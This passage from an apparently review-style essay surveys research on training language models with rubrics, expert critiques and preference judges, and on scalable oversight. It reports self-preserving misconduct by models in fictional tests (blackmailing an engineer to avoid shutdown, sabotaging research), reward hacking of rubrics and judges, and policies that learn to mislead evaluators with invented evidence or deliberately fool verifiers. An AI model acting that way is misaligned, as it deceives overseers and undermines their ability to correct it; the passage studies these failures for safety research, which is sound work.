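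Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained models to write video scripts and also changed the rubric along the way. When all eight of a model's attempts at a script fully met a criterion, it no longer distinguished between them, so another model replaced it. In one version of the method, the new criteria rewarded virtues. In another, they penalised flaws visible in the current attempts. For example, one script revealed that its ghost was really a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained. A model judge gave the following average scores, over four training runs for each method:

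| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 72.0 |
| New criteria reward virtues | 74.0 |
| New criteria penalise flaws | 75.8 |

Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the flaw-focused model's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric model's in 13, and were undecided on nine. This supports the idea that rubrics have too few criteria about what to leave out. Tian and colleagues wrote their criteria after looking at what the policy was getting wrong, which may explain why these criteria helped when the pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment made no difference. The students didn't compare either model with the untrained one, so their votes can't show whether training on the fixed rubric made the scripts worse.

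The annotators in Motwani and colleagues' study compared the trained model with the untrained one, but a 4-billion-parameter model has much to learn about plot and coherence. If it learned those and lost some of its voice, readers would probably still prefer it, just as readers in the toy model were better off when completeness rose by twice as much as voice fell. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to compare the rubric-trained model with one that had improved as much in other respects, for instance by training on readers' unexplained choices.

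A reader who compares one story from each model can't tell that one of the models has started writing much the same story every time. No criterion applied to a single story could catch this either, even though "don't repeat yourself" is easy to say. Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model's choice of words is less predictable. The model trained on the changing rubric kept about 93% of its original entropy, and the one trained on the fixed rubric kept about 73%.

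## When written feedback trains better than scores

A rubric summarises what somebody values, and the harm from training on one may come from that summarising. A developer could instead keep an expert's full critiques and train a judge to write similar ones. Ye and Benton provide the best evidence that this works, and they also tested training a judge on the expert's scores alone.

### Teaching a small judge

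An expert can't read every output a policy produces in training, so Ye and Benton had a small judge model grade the outputs and reserved the expert for teaching the judge. At least once every few hundred steps, they paused training, had the expert assess some of the policy's latest outputs, updated the judge, and resumed.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, their short-story task, Qwen3-8B was the policy and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in a proposed AI safety project, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both tasks, the small judge started as a copy of the policy. The expert wrote a long critique of each output, then gave the output a score out of 100.

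Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 assessments. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and Ye and Benton measured every cheaper method against that gain:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{method}} - E_{\text{start}}}{E_{\text{direct}} - E_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's average score before training, after direct training, or after training with the cheaper method. A method that recovers 35% of the gap raises the stories' average score by about 14 points, and one that recovers 80% raises it by about 31.

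| What the small judge received | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's assessments | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Five full assessments in its prompt, the same for every task | little | little |
| A few full assessments in its prompt, different for each task | about 35% | none |
| Training on full assessments | 80% to 100% | 100% |
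| Training on critiques without scores | about 80% | not reported |
| Training on scores without critiques | over-optimised within 200 steps | not reported |

A strong model wrote each rubric after reading ten outputs and both the expert's and the small judge's assessments of them. The criteria were meant to bring the small judge closer to the expert. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics at a time and combined the three that best matched the expert. They repeated this during training, but the later rubrics added little. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the grading instructions alone.

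Training the small judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment worked much better. For stories, it recovered the full gap with a third as many expert assessments as direct training used, and about 80% of the gap with a twentieth as many. For research plans, it recovered the full gap with a tenth as many.

In the version without scores, the small judge read the expert's critique, wrote its own assessment and score, and then learned to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. This did as well as a version that used the same amount of data but also included the expert's scores. The judge that learned only from scores had as many expert assessments as the version that recovered the whole gap, but policies still over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update.

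Other researchers have also found that written feedback reduces the amount of training data needed. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarization with 20% of the samples. For image generation, *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a judge that writes a critique before scoring and needs 10 to 20 times less data than comparable judges that only give a number.

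### What a summary leaves behind

Thousands of critiques may convey more than any summary of them. An editor could condense a year of comments on stories into "conveys feeling through objects", but the comments themselves would show where that rule holds. For example, milk works in one story, a locket with a photograph in it doesn't work in another, and a third story has a good object but a last line that explains it. A judge model that learns from enough of these cases might pick up a distinction that the editor could never have stated as a rule. Written criticism might therefore convey some tacit qualities, because each comment only has to respond to one story.

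New critiques can also address new faults as the policy changes. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) gives an example from training a model to negotiate. Early comments on one scenario were about basic faults, such as dismissive language and repeatedly rejecting low offers. Later comments on the same scenario were about overcomplicated bonus schemes and the lack of a clean closing offer. A rubric based on the early comments would not cover bonus schemes. Similarly, a rubric that asks for ordinary objects can't be used to detect that the policy now puts groceries in every kitchen.

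Ye and Benton have some evidence that fresh assessments help. They took the small judges from different stages of one story-writing run and used each to train a new policy from the beginning. The judge that had seen only the original model's stories couldn't recover the full gap, but the judges from the next two stages could. Those later judges had also learned from more assessments, though, so the amount of data may have mattered as well as its freshness.

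The comparison between critiques and rubrics is also less clear than it looks in the table. Each rubric drew on ten assessments, while the trained judges learned from thousands. When Ye and Benton put five full assessments in the small judge's prompt, the policy over-optimised sooner than it did with a rubric, so the rubric was more useful than a handful of critiques. They didn't test a rubric that drew on thousands of critiques, so the trained judges' advantage could come from the amount of feedback or from changing the judge's parameters instead of its instructions.

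### Human critiques and choices

The comparison between critiques and scores has a similar problem. The judge that learned only from scores gave a number right after reading a story, while the other judges wrote an assessment first. It therefore had neither the expert's critiques to learn from nor the chance to reason before scoring. A fairer test would have both judges write an assessment first and vary only whether they learn from critiques.

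Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that test with human-written critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their judges compared two answers, wrote a critique and chose one of the answers. Some judges earned a reward only for choosing the answer people had preferred. Others could also earn a bonus if their critique made the same main points as a person's.

The bonus matters because a judge that picks between two answers is often right by luck. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, missed the human critic's main points in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. Rewarding only the choice reinforces whatever critique came before it. The judges that learned only from choices wrote much like the teachers in Sommers's study, often praising answers as "comprehensive" and "clear". Those that also learned from human critiques used more words like "incorrect" and "unrelated",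 and their critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judges that learned only from choices.

Judges that had learned from critiques were also somewhat more accurate, averaging 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for judges that had learned only from choices. (The paper gives 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match its own scores.) Wang and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies. Four outside models compared the policies' answers. They preferred the policy whose judge had learned from critiques 52% of the time and the other policy 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so it didn't win by writing more.

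*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on 60,000 pairs, only 12,000 of which came with a human critique. A model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of any new pair should cover, and the judge earned extra reward for covering them correctly. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 65.9% with choices alone to 69.2%. Accuracy also rose as the researchers used more human critiques, from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

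The results on fiction are the most interesting for legibility bias. The table shows how often judges agreed with Reddit readers' votes on the pairs of stories in LitBench.

| Judge | Best result from choices alone | With human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Li and colleagues, 12 billion parameters | 69.3% | 69.6% |

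In these three comparisons, the judges trained with human critiques predicted readers' taste slightly better, but the gains were smaller than the average across all the benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gain on LitBench was the smallest of the seven. This could be because readers' reasons for liking a story are hard to put into words, or because the critiques, which came from a general collection of comments on chatbot answers, contained little about fiction. On a different test of writing quality, the critiques raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' judges by three to four points.

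When Li and colleagues trained judges only to imitate the critiques, the judges agreed with readers less than the untrained models did. For the larger model, agreement fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Imitation had worked very well for Ye and Benton, but their critiques all came from one expert and concerned exactly the kind of story the judge would assess. Many people's comments on many kinds of answer are probably harder to learn from by imitation.

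### An expert who explains before scoring

Ye and Benton's expert both wrote the critiques and measured how well they worked, which limits what the experiment can reveal about legibility bias. The expert was told to critique each story and then score it "based on this critique", so any reaction to a story's timing that it couldn't put into words was unlikely to affect the score. A policy could therefore lose good timing and still appear to have recovered 100% of the gap.

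The same arrangement could explain why critiques without scores did as well as critiques with them. If a score follows from the critique, the small judge learns almost nothing new from the score. The result might differ for an editor who picks the milk version first and struggles to explain why.

The expert was also instructed to insist on logical coherence and to mark down clichés and explicit philosophical musings. These qualities are easy to name, although the instructions also covered the experience of reading the story as a whole. The 100% mark is not as high as it sounds, because training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the stories all alike, and Ye and Benton had to choose a point at which to stop that training. They also ran each method only once or twice.

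The gains are still real. Coherence and freedom from cliché matter to readers, and 31 points is a large improvement. But to find out whether anything was lost, someone would have to show readers the stories and ask which they prefer, without asking them to explain why.

### When the measure gives no reasons

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, came closer to that test. They trained a large model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes and to answer with a single letter. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs, and they used it as the reference judge in the later experiments. They then trained smaller judges to match its choices, some answering with just a letter and others reasoning in writing first.

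The judges that reasoned matched the reference more often at every size. Fein and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because their judges learned by imitating another model's explanations. When Raychev and colleagues trained a judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning, it matched the reference 64.7% of the time. A judge of the same size that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning reached 83.2%.

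But the more accurate judges were usually worse at training policies. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with a judge that gave no reasons reached a higher peak, according to the reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the standard scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60.

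This seems to contradict Ye and Benton, whose best judges all wrote before scoring. One difference is that Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for the final choice, with no expert critiques to guide the reasoning. A judge could therefore adopt any argument that tended to lead to the right choice. That argument might fail on unfamiliar stories written by a policy during training.

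In both experiments, the most successful judge worked in the same way as the one that measured success. Ye and Benton's expert gave reasons before scoring, and judges that did the same performed best. Raychev and colleagues' reference gave no reasons, and neither did the judges that trained the best policies. Judges that work alike may share preferences that readers don't have, which would undermine both results. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and a small check gives it some support. A different and much larger model compared stories from two of the settings and chose those from the policy trained without reasons in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

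Leaving out the judge's written reasons didn't preserve variety either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without them began with the same line. The reference judge, which compared only two stories at a time, still rated these stories highly.

### Obvious features in unexplained choices

Reward models trained on unexplained preferences tend to rely too heavily on superficial features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this reliance in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They compared the preferences of people, four reward models that output a number, and three large models acting as judges.

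People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models also favoured vague answers that touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with the reward models' choices (0.36).

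Part of the cause was in the training data. In a sample of it, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Suppose a reward model has nothing else to go on. Under the formula used for comparative judgement, it should score the answer with jargon higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

The extra 0.18 for jargon is small and accurately reflects the data. But a policy trained on the scores can gain it on every answer by adding jargon, whether or not jargon was why people preferred the original answers. They may have chosen those answers because the writers knew the subject.

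So a reward that uses no written feedback can also favour obvious qualities over the ones people value. The features in this study are all easy to name, and most are easy to detect. A developer who replaces a rubric with preferences to protect a story's timing may get a reward model that has mostly learned about length.

The large models acting as judges had different weaknesses from the reward models. They preferred the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people and a similar share for the reward models. The judges gave a brief justification only after choosing, so the result doesn't show what happens when a judge explains first.

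Participants in this study had to justify each choice in words, and they knew in advance that the researchers would reject careless justifications. The poster experiment gives some reason to suspect that this changed what they chose. The three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues partly repaired the reward models. They rewrote answers that people had rejected to add one of the features, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 23 and 17 points, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. To make these examples, the researchers had to describe each feature to the model that rewrote the answers. A developer could use the same method against any fault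 that somebody has noticed and named, but it offers no obvious way to restore a tacit quality.

### Reasons that carry over to new situations

Words may have another advantage over scores because they can give reasons, which can apply to cases nobody thought of. The clearest evidence comes from a study of principles, not criticism. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

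Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, and training on the best set of these reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The right action was the same in both sets, so the explanations probably made much of the difference.

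Training worked better still on examples less similar to the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit, while the test-like dilemmas did not.

The closest this study came to training a model on comments about its own outputs was the last step in preparing the advice. Claude reviewed each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants Claude to behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%. As in the earlier work on Constitutional AI, the model learned by imitating the finished answers, so it also learned whatever else the rewriting had changed.

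Kutasov and colleagues expected that teaching a model some parts of a character might bring out the rest. If that also happens with prose, an editor who explains why the milk belongs in the story could improve the last lines a model writes without mentioning them. The study can't show whether this happens with prose, because blackmail is easy to name and recognise, and the researchers didn't measure whether the model's writing had lost anything a reader would struggle to describe.

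## Supervising models through criticism

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems when people cannot fully evaluate the work themselves, or cannot evaluate enough of it. The researchers who trained Claude not to blackmail could tell whether they had succeeded, because people recognise blackmail when they read it. They would find it much harder to judge a model's plan for a five-year research programme. Most scalable oversight methods rely on objections being easier to check than to think of. For example, a manager who would never find the security hole in a long program may still understand a two-sentence explanation of it.

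One model can therefore act as a critic and point out flaws in another's work. Two models can debate in front of a weaker judge, each attacking the other's answer. Or people can write principles and have a model apply them to far more answers than people could read, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. In each case, the supervisor acts on what a person or model has been able to put into words.

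### Critics and debates

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and explained each one in writing, as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

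People preferred model-written critiques to contractors' critiques 63% of the time on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

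The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second readers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Even so, the critic found many real faults that the first reader had missed.

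CriticGPT learned mostly from faults that somebody could explain, because each inserted bug came with an explanation. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, with no known bug to refer to, they agreed with one another less, and training on those comparisons alone produced a worse critic. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a real bug may be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs. They also did not train a policy with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they warn that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into the data.

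Debate is based on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not help judges with little time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that models trained only to be persuasive could help both people and weaker models reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task, but they did clearly better than when answering alone only if the debaters had information that the judges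 lacked.

Most of the earlier experiments used questions about a story that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so the debaters' arguments consisted largely of verified quotations, which are very easy to check. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a debate would go if the question were whether the story was good.

### Reasons and unease

In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a function that opened only files in a particular folder. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT objected that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can test this objection in a minute, whereas an unexplained thumbs-down contains no specific claim to test. If the objection is wrong, a developer can correct the critic.

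Unexplained verdicts can also hide prejudice. A supervisor may mark down a research plan because the English is awkward, or approve one because it sounds like the supervisor's own work. Supervisors can invent respectable reasons for such verdicts, but a colleague can at least compare a stated reason with the supervisor's other verdicts and ask, for example, why one plan was rejected for its small sample when another with a smaller sample was approved.

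A supervisor who counts only stated flaws may throw away useful information. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 research plans, of which 20 are bad in ways that are hard to specify. The supervisor feels uneasy about 12 of the 20 bad plans and 16 of the 80 good ones, but can give a convincing objection to only three plans, all of them bad. If only stated objections count, the supervisor approves 97 plans, including 17 bad ones. If the supervisor instead rejects every plan that causes unease, only eight bad plans are approved, but 16 good ones are rejected.

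In this example, 43% of the plans that make the supervisor uneasy are bad, compared with 20% of all plans. Most of the plans that cause unease are therefore fine, but the difference is enough to justify a second review. If the unease were mere prejudice, it would be as common for good plans as for bad ones, and a second review would be a waste of time. The supervisor can test this by recording the unease before looking for reasons, and later checking how the plans turned out. The results may be disappointing, since simple formulas have often predicted outcomes better than experts' overall impressions.

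### Fewer complaints, same mistakes

A policy trained on criticism might also learn to avoid criticism instead of errors. Suppose 10% of a model's programs contain an obvious bug and another 10% contain a subtle one, and the critic catches 90% of the obvious bugs but only 10% of the subtle ones. The critic then flags 10% of all programs. If training turns every obvious bug into a subtle one, the critic flags only 2%, even though 20% of the programs still contain a bug.

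Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but people's approval rose.

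| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

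*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model did not see the stories at all. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly and had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

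Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference experiment with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They still think it plausible that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people.

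Scalable oversight has to deal with judges who cannot check the facts. But a capable policy can usually find the facts, and the repeated experiment suggests that training may then favour the truth even when the reward comes from general preferences. This weakens the programming result less, though that result comes from only ten evaluators and one small model.

None of these rewards used written critiques, so the experiments do not show that putting criticism into words causes the problem. If anything, they give developers a reason to be cautious about replacing written criticism with overall approval, which a policy can also exploit.

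### The price of checkable answers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a model's solutions to arithmetic word problems easier to check. They first rewarded the model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate.

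The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In the next round, the verifier learned from both these solutions and older ones, so the prover had to find new ways to fool it.

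Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and much more often correct, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid it by using any method to find the answer and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

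The verifier had to be the right size relative to the prover. In the main experiments, it used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. The method also needed problems with known answers, because the rewards for both roles depended on which solutions were correct.

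Because these problems had known answers, the researchers could see the drop in accuracy. A developer who trained a model to write research plans that a weak judge could easily follow might lose quality in a similar way without knowing it, because no score would show the loss. For example, the model could drop a good idea because it takes too long to justify.

### Three kinds of mistake

Legibility bias threatens some kinds of work more than others. Suppose a model writes that Mill Street closed to cars in 2019, when it actually closed in 2021. A critic who notices the mistake can cite the council's minutes, which anyone can check. The main danger is that nobody notices, and more or better critics should make that less likely.

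Poor taste is harder to demonstrate. An editor may never be able to explain why the last five words of the milk version work, but readers can say within a minute which opening they prefer. Their preference is good evidence because a story is supposed to work on readers. Training on written criticism could damage a story's timing, but developers can easily check for this by asking readers which version they prefer.

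The flaw in a subtly bad research plan can be hard to point to and hard to detect by other means. Suppose a model proposes to measure the effect of closing Mill Street by comparing shop takings before and after. An experienced researcher might accept each of the sample, the dates and the statistics, and still feel that the study won't answer the question. A critic would have no single sentence to quote. Most readers' overall preferences wouldn't help either, because the plan looks sensible, and the results won't come in for a year. Advice about a career or a lawsuit can have the same problem when every step is reasonable but the advice is wrong for the person who asked.

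Legibility bias therefore threatens this third kind of work most. A policy can learn to remove every flaw that a reviewer would mention and still propose studies that are not worth doing. An expert's unease is also hardest to trust here, because experts rarely find out how the plans they rejected would have turned out.

### Dropping criteria at random

Most of the proposed remedies change the rubric. Yang and colleagues, whose weak judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's had peaked, tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% or so of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a given question on the rest. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on many of the steps.

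Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer's result on that criterion is above the average for its group. If the software drops each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second's only 1, so the answer that is better on several criteria gets a steadier reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

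Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, according to the stronger judge. Peak scores hardly changed. By step 600, the science score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

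Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria are near-duplicates and the software drops each independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the shared requirement half the time and raised the scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of these comparisons are based on a single training run each.

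Dropout cannot reward a quality that nobody wrote down, whether omitted or tacit, because it only selects from the written criteria. It might still protect such a quality indirectly. Late in ordinary training, the science answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, while the dropout models' answers stayed more varied. A varied style leaves more room for a good voice, but nobody measured whether the voice was better.

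### Revising the rubric during training

A criterion can also fail because its wording is too loose. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. One judge still gave credit 82% of the time, and a newer one did so 70% of the time.

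Their method scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, it puts more weight on the types of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites unclear criteria, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel.

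Training on the changing rubric raised accuracy on a test of medical research questions with known answers by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. It also raised scores on HealthBench's hardest questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The changes during training seem to matter. A fresh model trained on the finished rubric improved only from 8.8 to 9.0 on HealthBench, while the model trained on the changing rubric reached 13.0. The researchers ran each version only once.

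Because each revision must preserve the original requirement, revising the wording cannot add a quality that the rubric omits. But the method also multiplies an answer's rubric score by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that scores zero for concision loses half its rubric score. This makes the final score depend on three qualities that rubrics often omit, all of which are easy to name. A tacit quality affects the multiplier only if the judge happens to count it as part of coherence.

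*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria to the rubric during training. A model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns important differences that the rubric doesn't cover into criteria, usually about eight for each question. For example, one rubric gave credit for explaining that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers explained this, but one also included an irrelevant fact about acids. The original rubric gave them the same score, but comparing them could reveal the difference.

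Adding criteria in this way raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Having the model suggest criteria after comparing two answers worked better than having it do so after reading only one. Some of the new criteria discouraged bad habits, such as listing too many things, which is useful because rubrics tend to reward answers for what they include.

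Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which a complete rubric would push the policy and $g_R$ the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

The maximum possible error falls with the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a criterion that belongs in the rubric lowers it. The proof assumes that quality is a weighted list of things an answer either does or does not do. That assumption suits omitted qualities but is doubtful for tacit ones, since the effect of "next to the other milk" may depend on every sentence before it.

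Comparing two versions might still help someone describe a quality that had seemed tacit. A model shown the pavement and footfall versions side by side could well write "uses everyday words". But in this method a model decides which differences matter. If readers first chose the better answer without giving reasons, the model could look for what distinguished the answers they liked, and developers could test its descriptions on new pairs.

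### Attacking a rubric before use

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Rubric Dropout, looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia could get full marks. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion and identifies the answer's defect. A second model checks that the defect is real and serious. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

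The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote straight from the question gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time. The revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. When a model listed possible defects without writing an answer that contained them, the figure was 71.7%. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement did not come from adding many criteria.

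Policies trained on the revised rubrics also did better. For the weakest of three policies, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival rubrics. For the strongest policy, it rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%, barely above the 42.2% for the best rival rubrics.

This method can find qualities that the rubric omits, including some that no policy has yet learned to neglect, but it can't find tacit ones, because an attack succeeds only if one model can name the defect and another can confirm it. A person could extend the method by reading an answer that received full marks and saying only that it was bad. That would reveal a gap in the rubric, but someone would still have to describe the fault before anyone could fix the rubric.

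### Asking people which is better

Developers can instead leave the rubric unchanged and check the policy separately. Every few hundred steps, they could show people pairs of outputs, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, without saying which is which. The readers would choose the better output without being given criteria or having to explain their choice, much as in comparative judgement. A tacit quality can affect every choice, so if training is destroying it, the current policy should start losing these comparisons.

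With $n$ independent comparisons between evenly matched policies, the standard error of the win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. This is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 2.5 for 400, so a developer would need about 400 to distinguish a 45% win rate from an even split. Reading 400 comparisons at three minutes each would take 20 hours.

These verdicts should stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to exploit the readers' weaknesses. Developers will still want to act on the verdicts, for instance by going back to an earlier version. This is less risky because choosing one of eight saved versions passes on at most three bits of information. The readers should also see several outputs from each version together, or they may not notice if every story begins the same way.

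If readers start to prefer the earlier version, developers still need to find out why. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that could help by working out which weights on a rubric's criteria fit a person's choices. Suppose a rubric covers only argument and evidence, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. A reader prefers a text that is 1 point better on argument and 3 points worse on evidence than the alternative, which requires $w$ to be above 0.75. In a second comparison, the reader prefers a text that is 1 point worse on argument and 1 point better on evidence, which requires $w$ to be below 0.5. No weights fit both choices. The reader may have been inconsistent or may not simply add up the criteria, but the rubric may also be missing something, such as voice.

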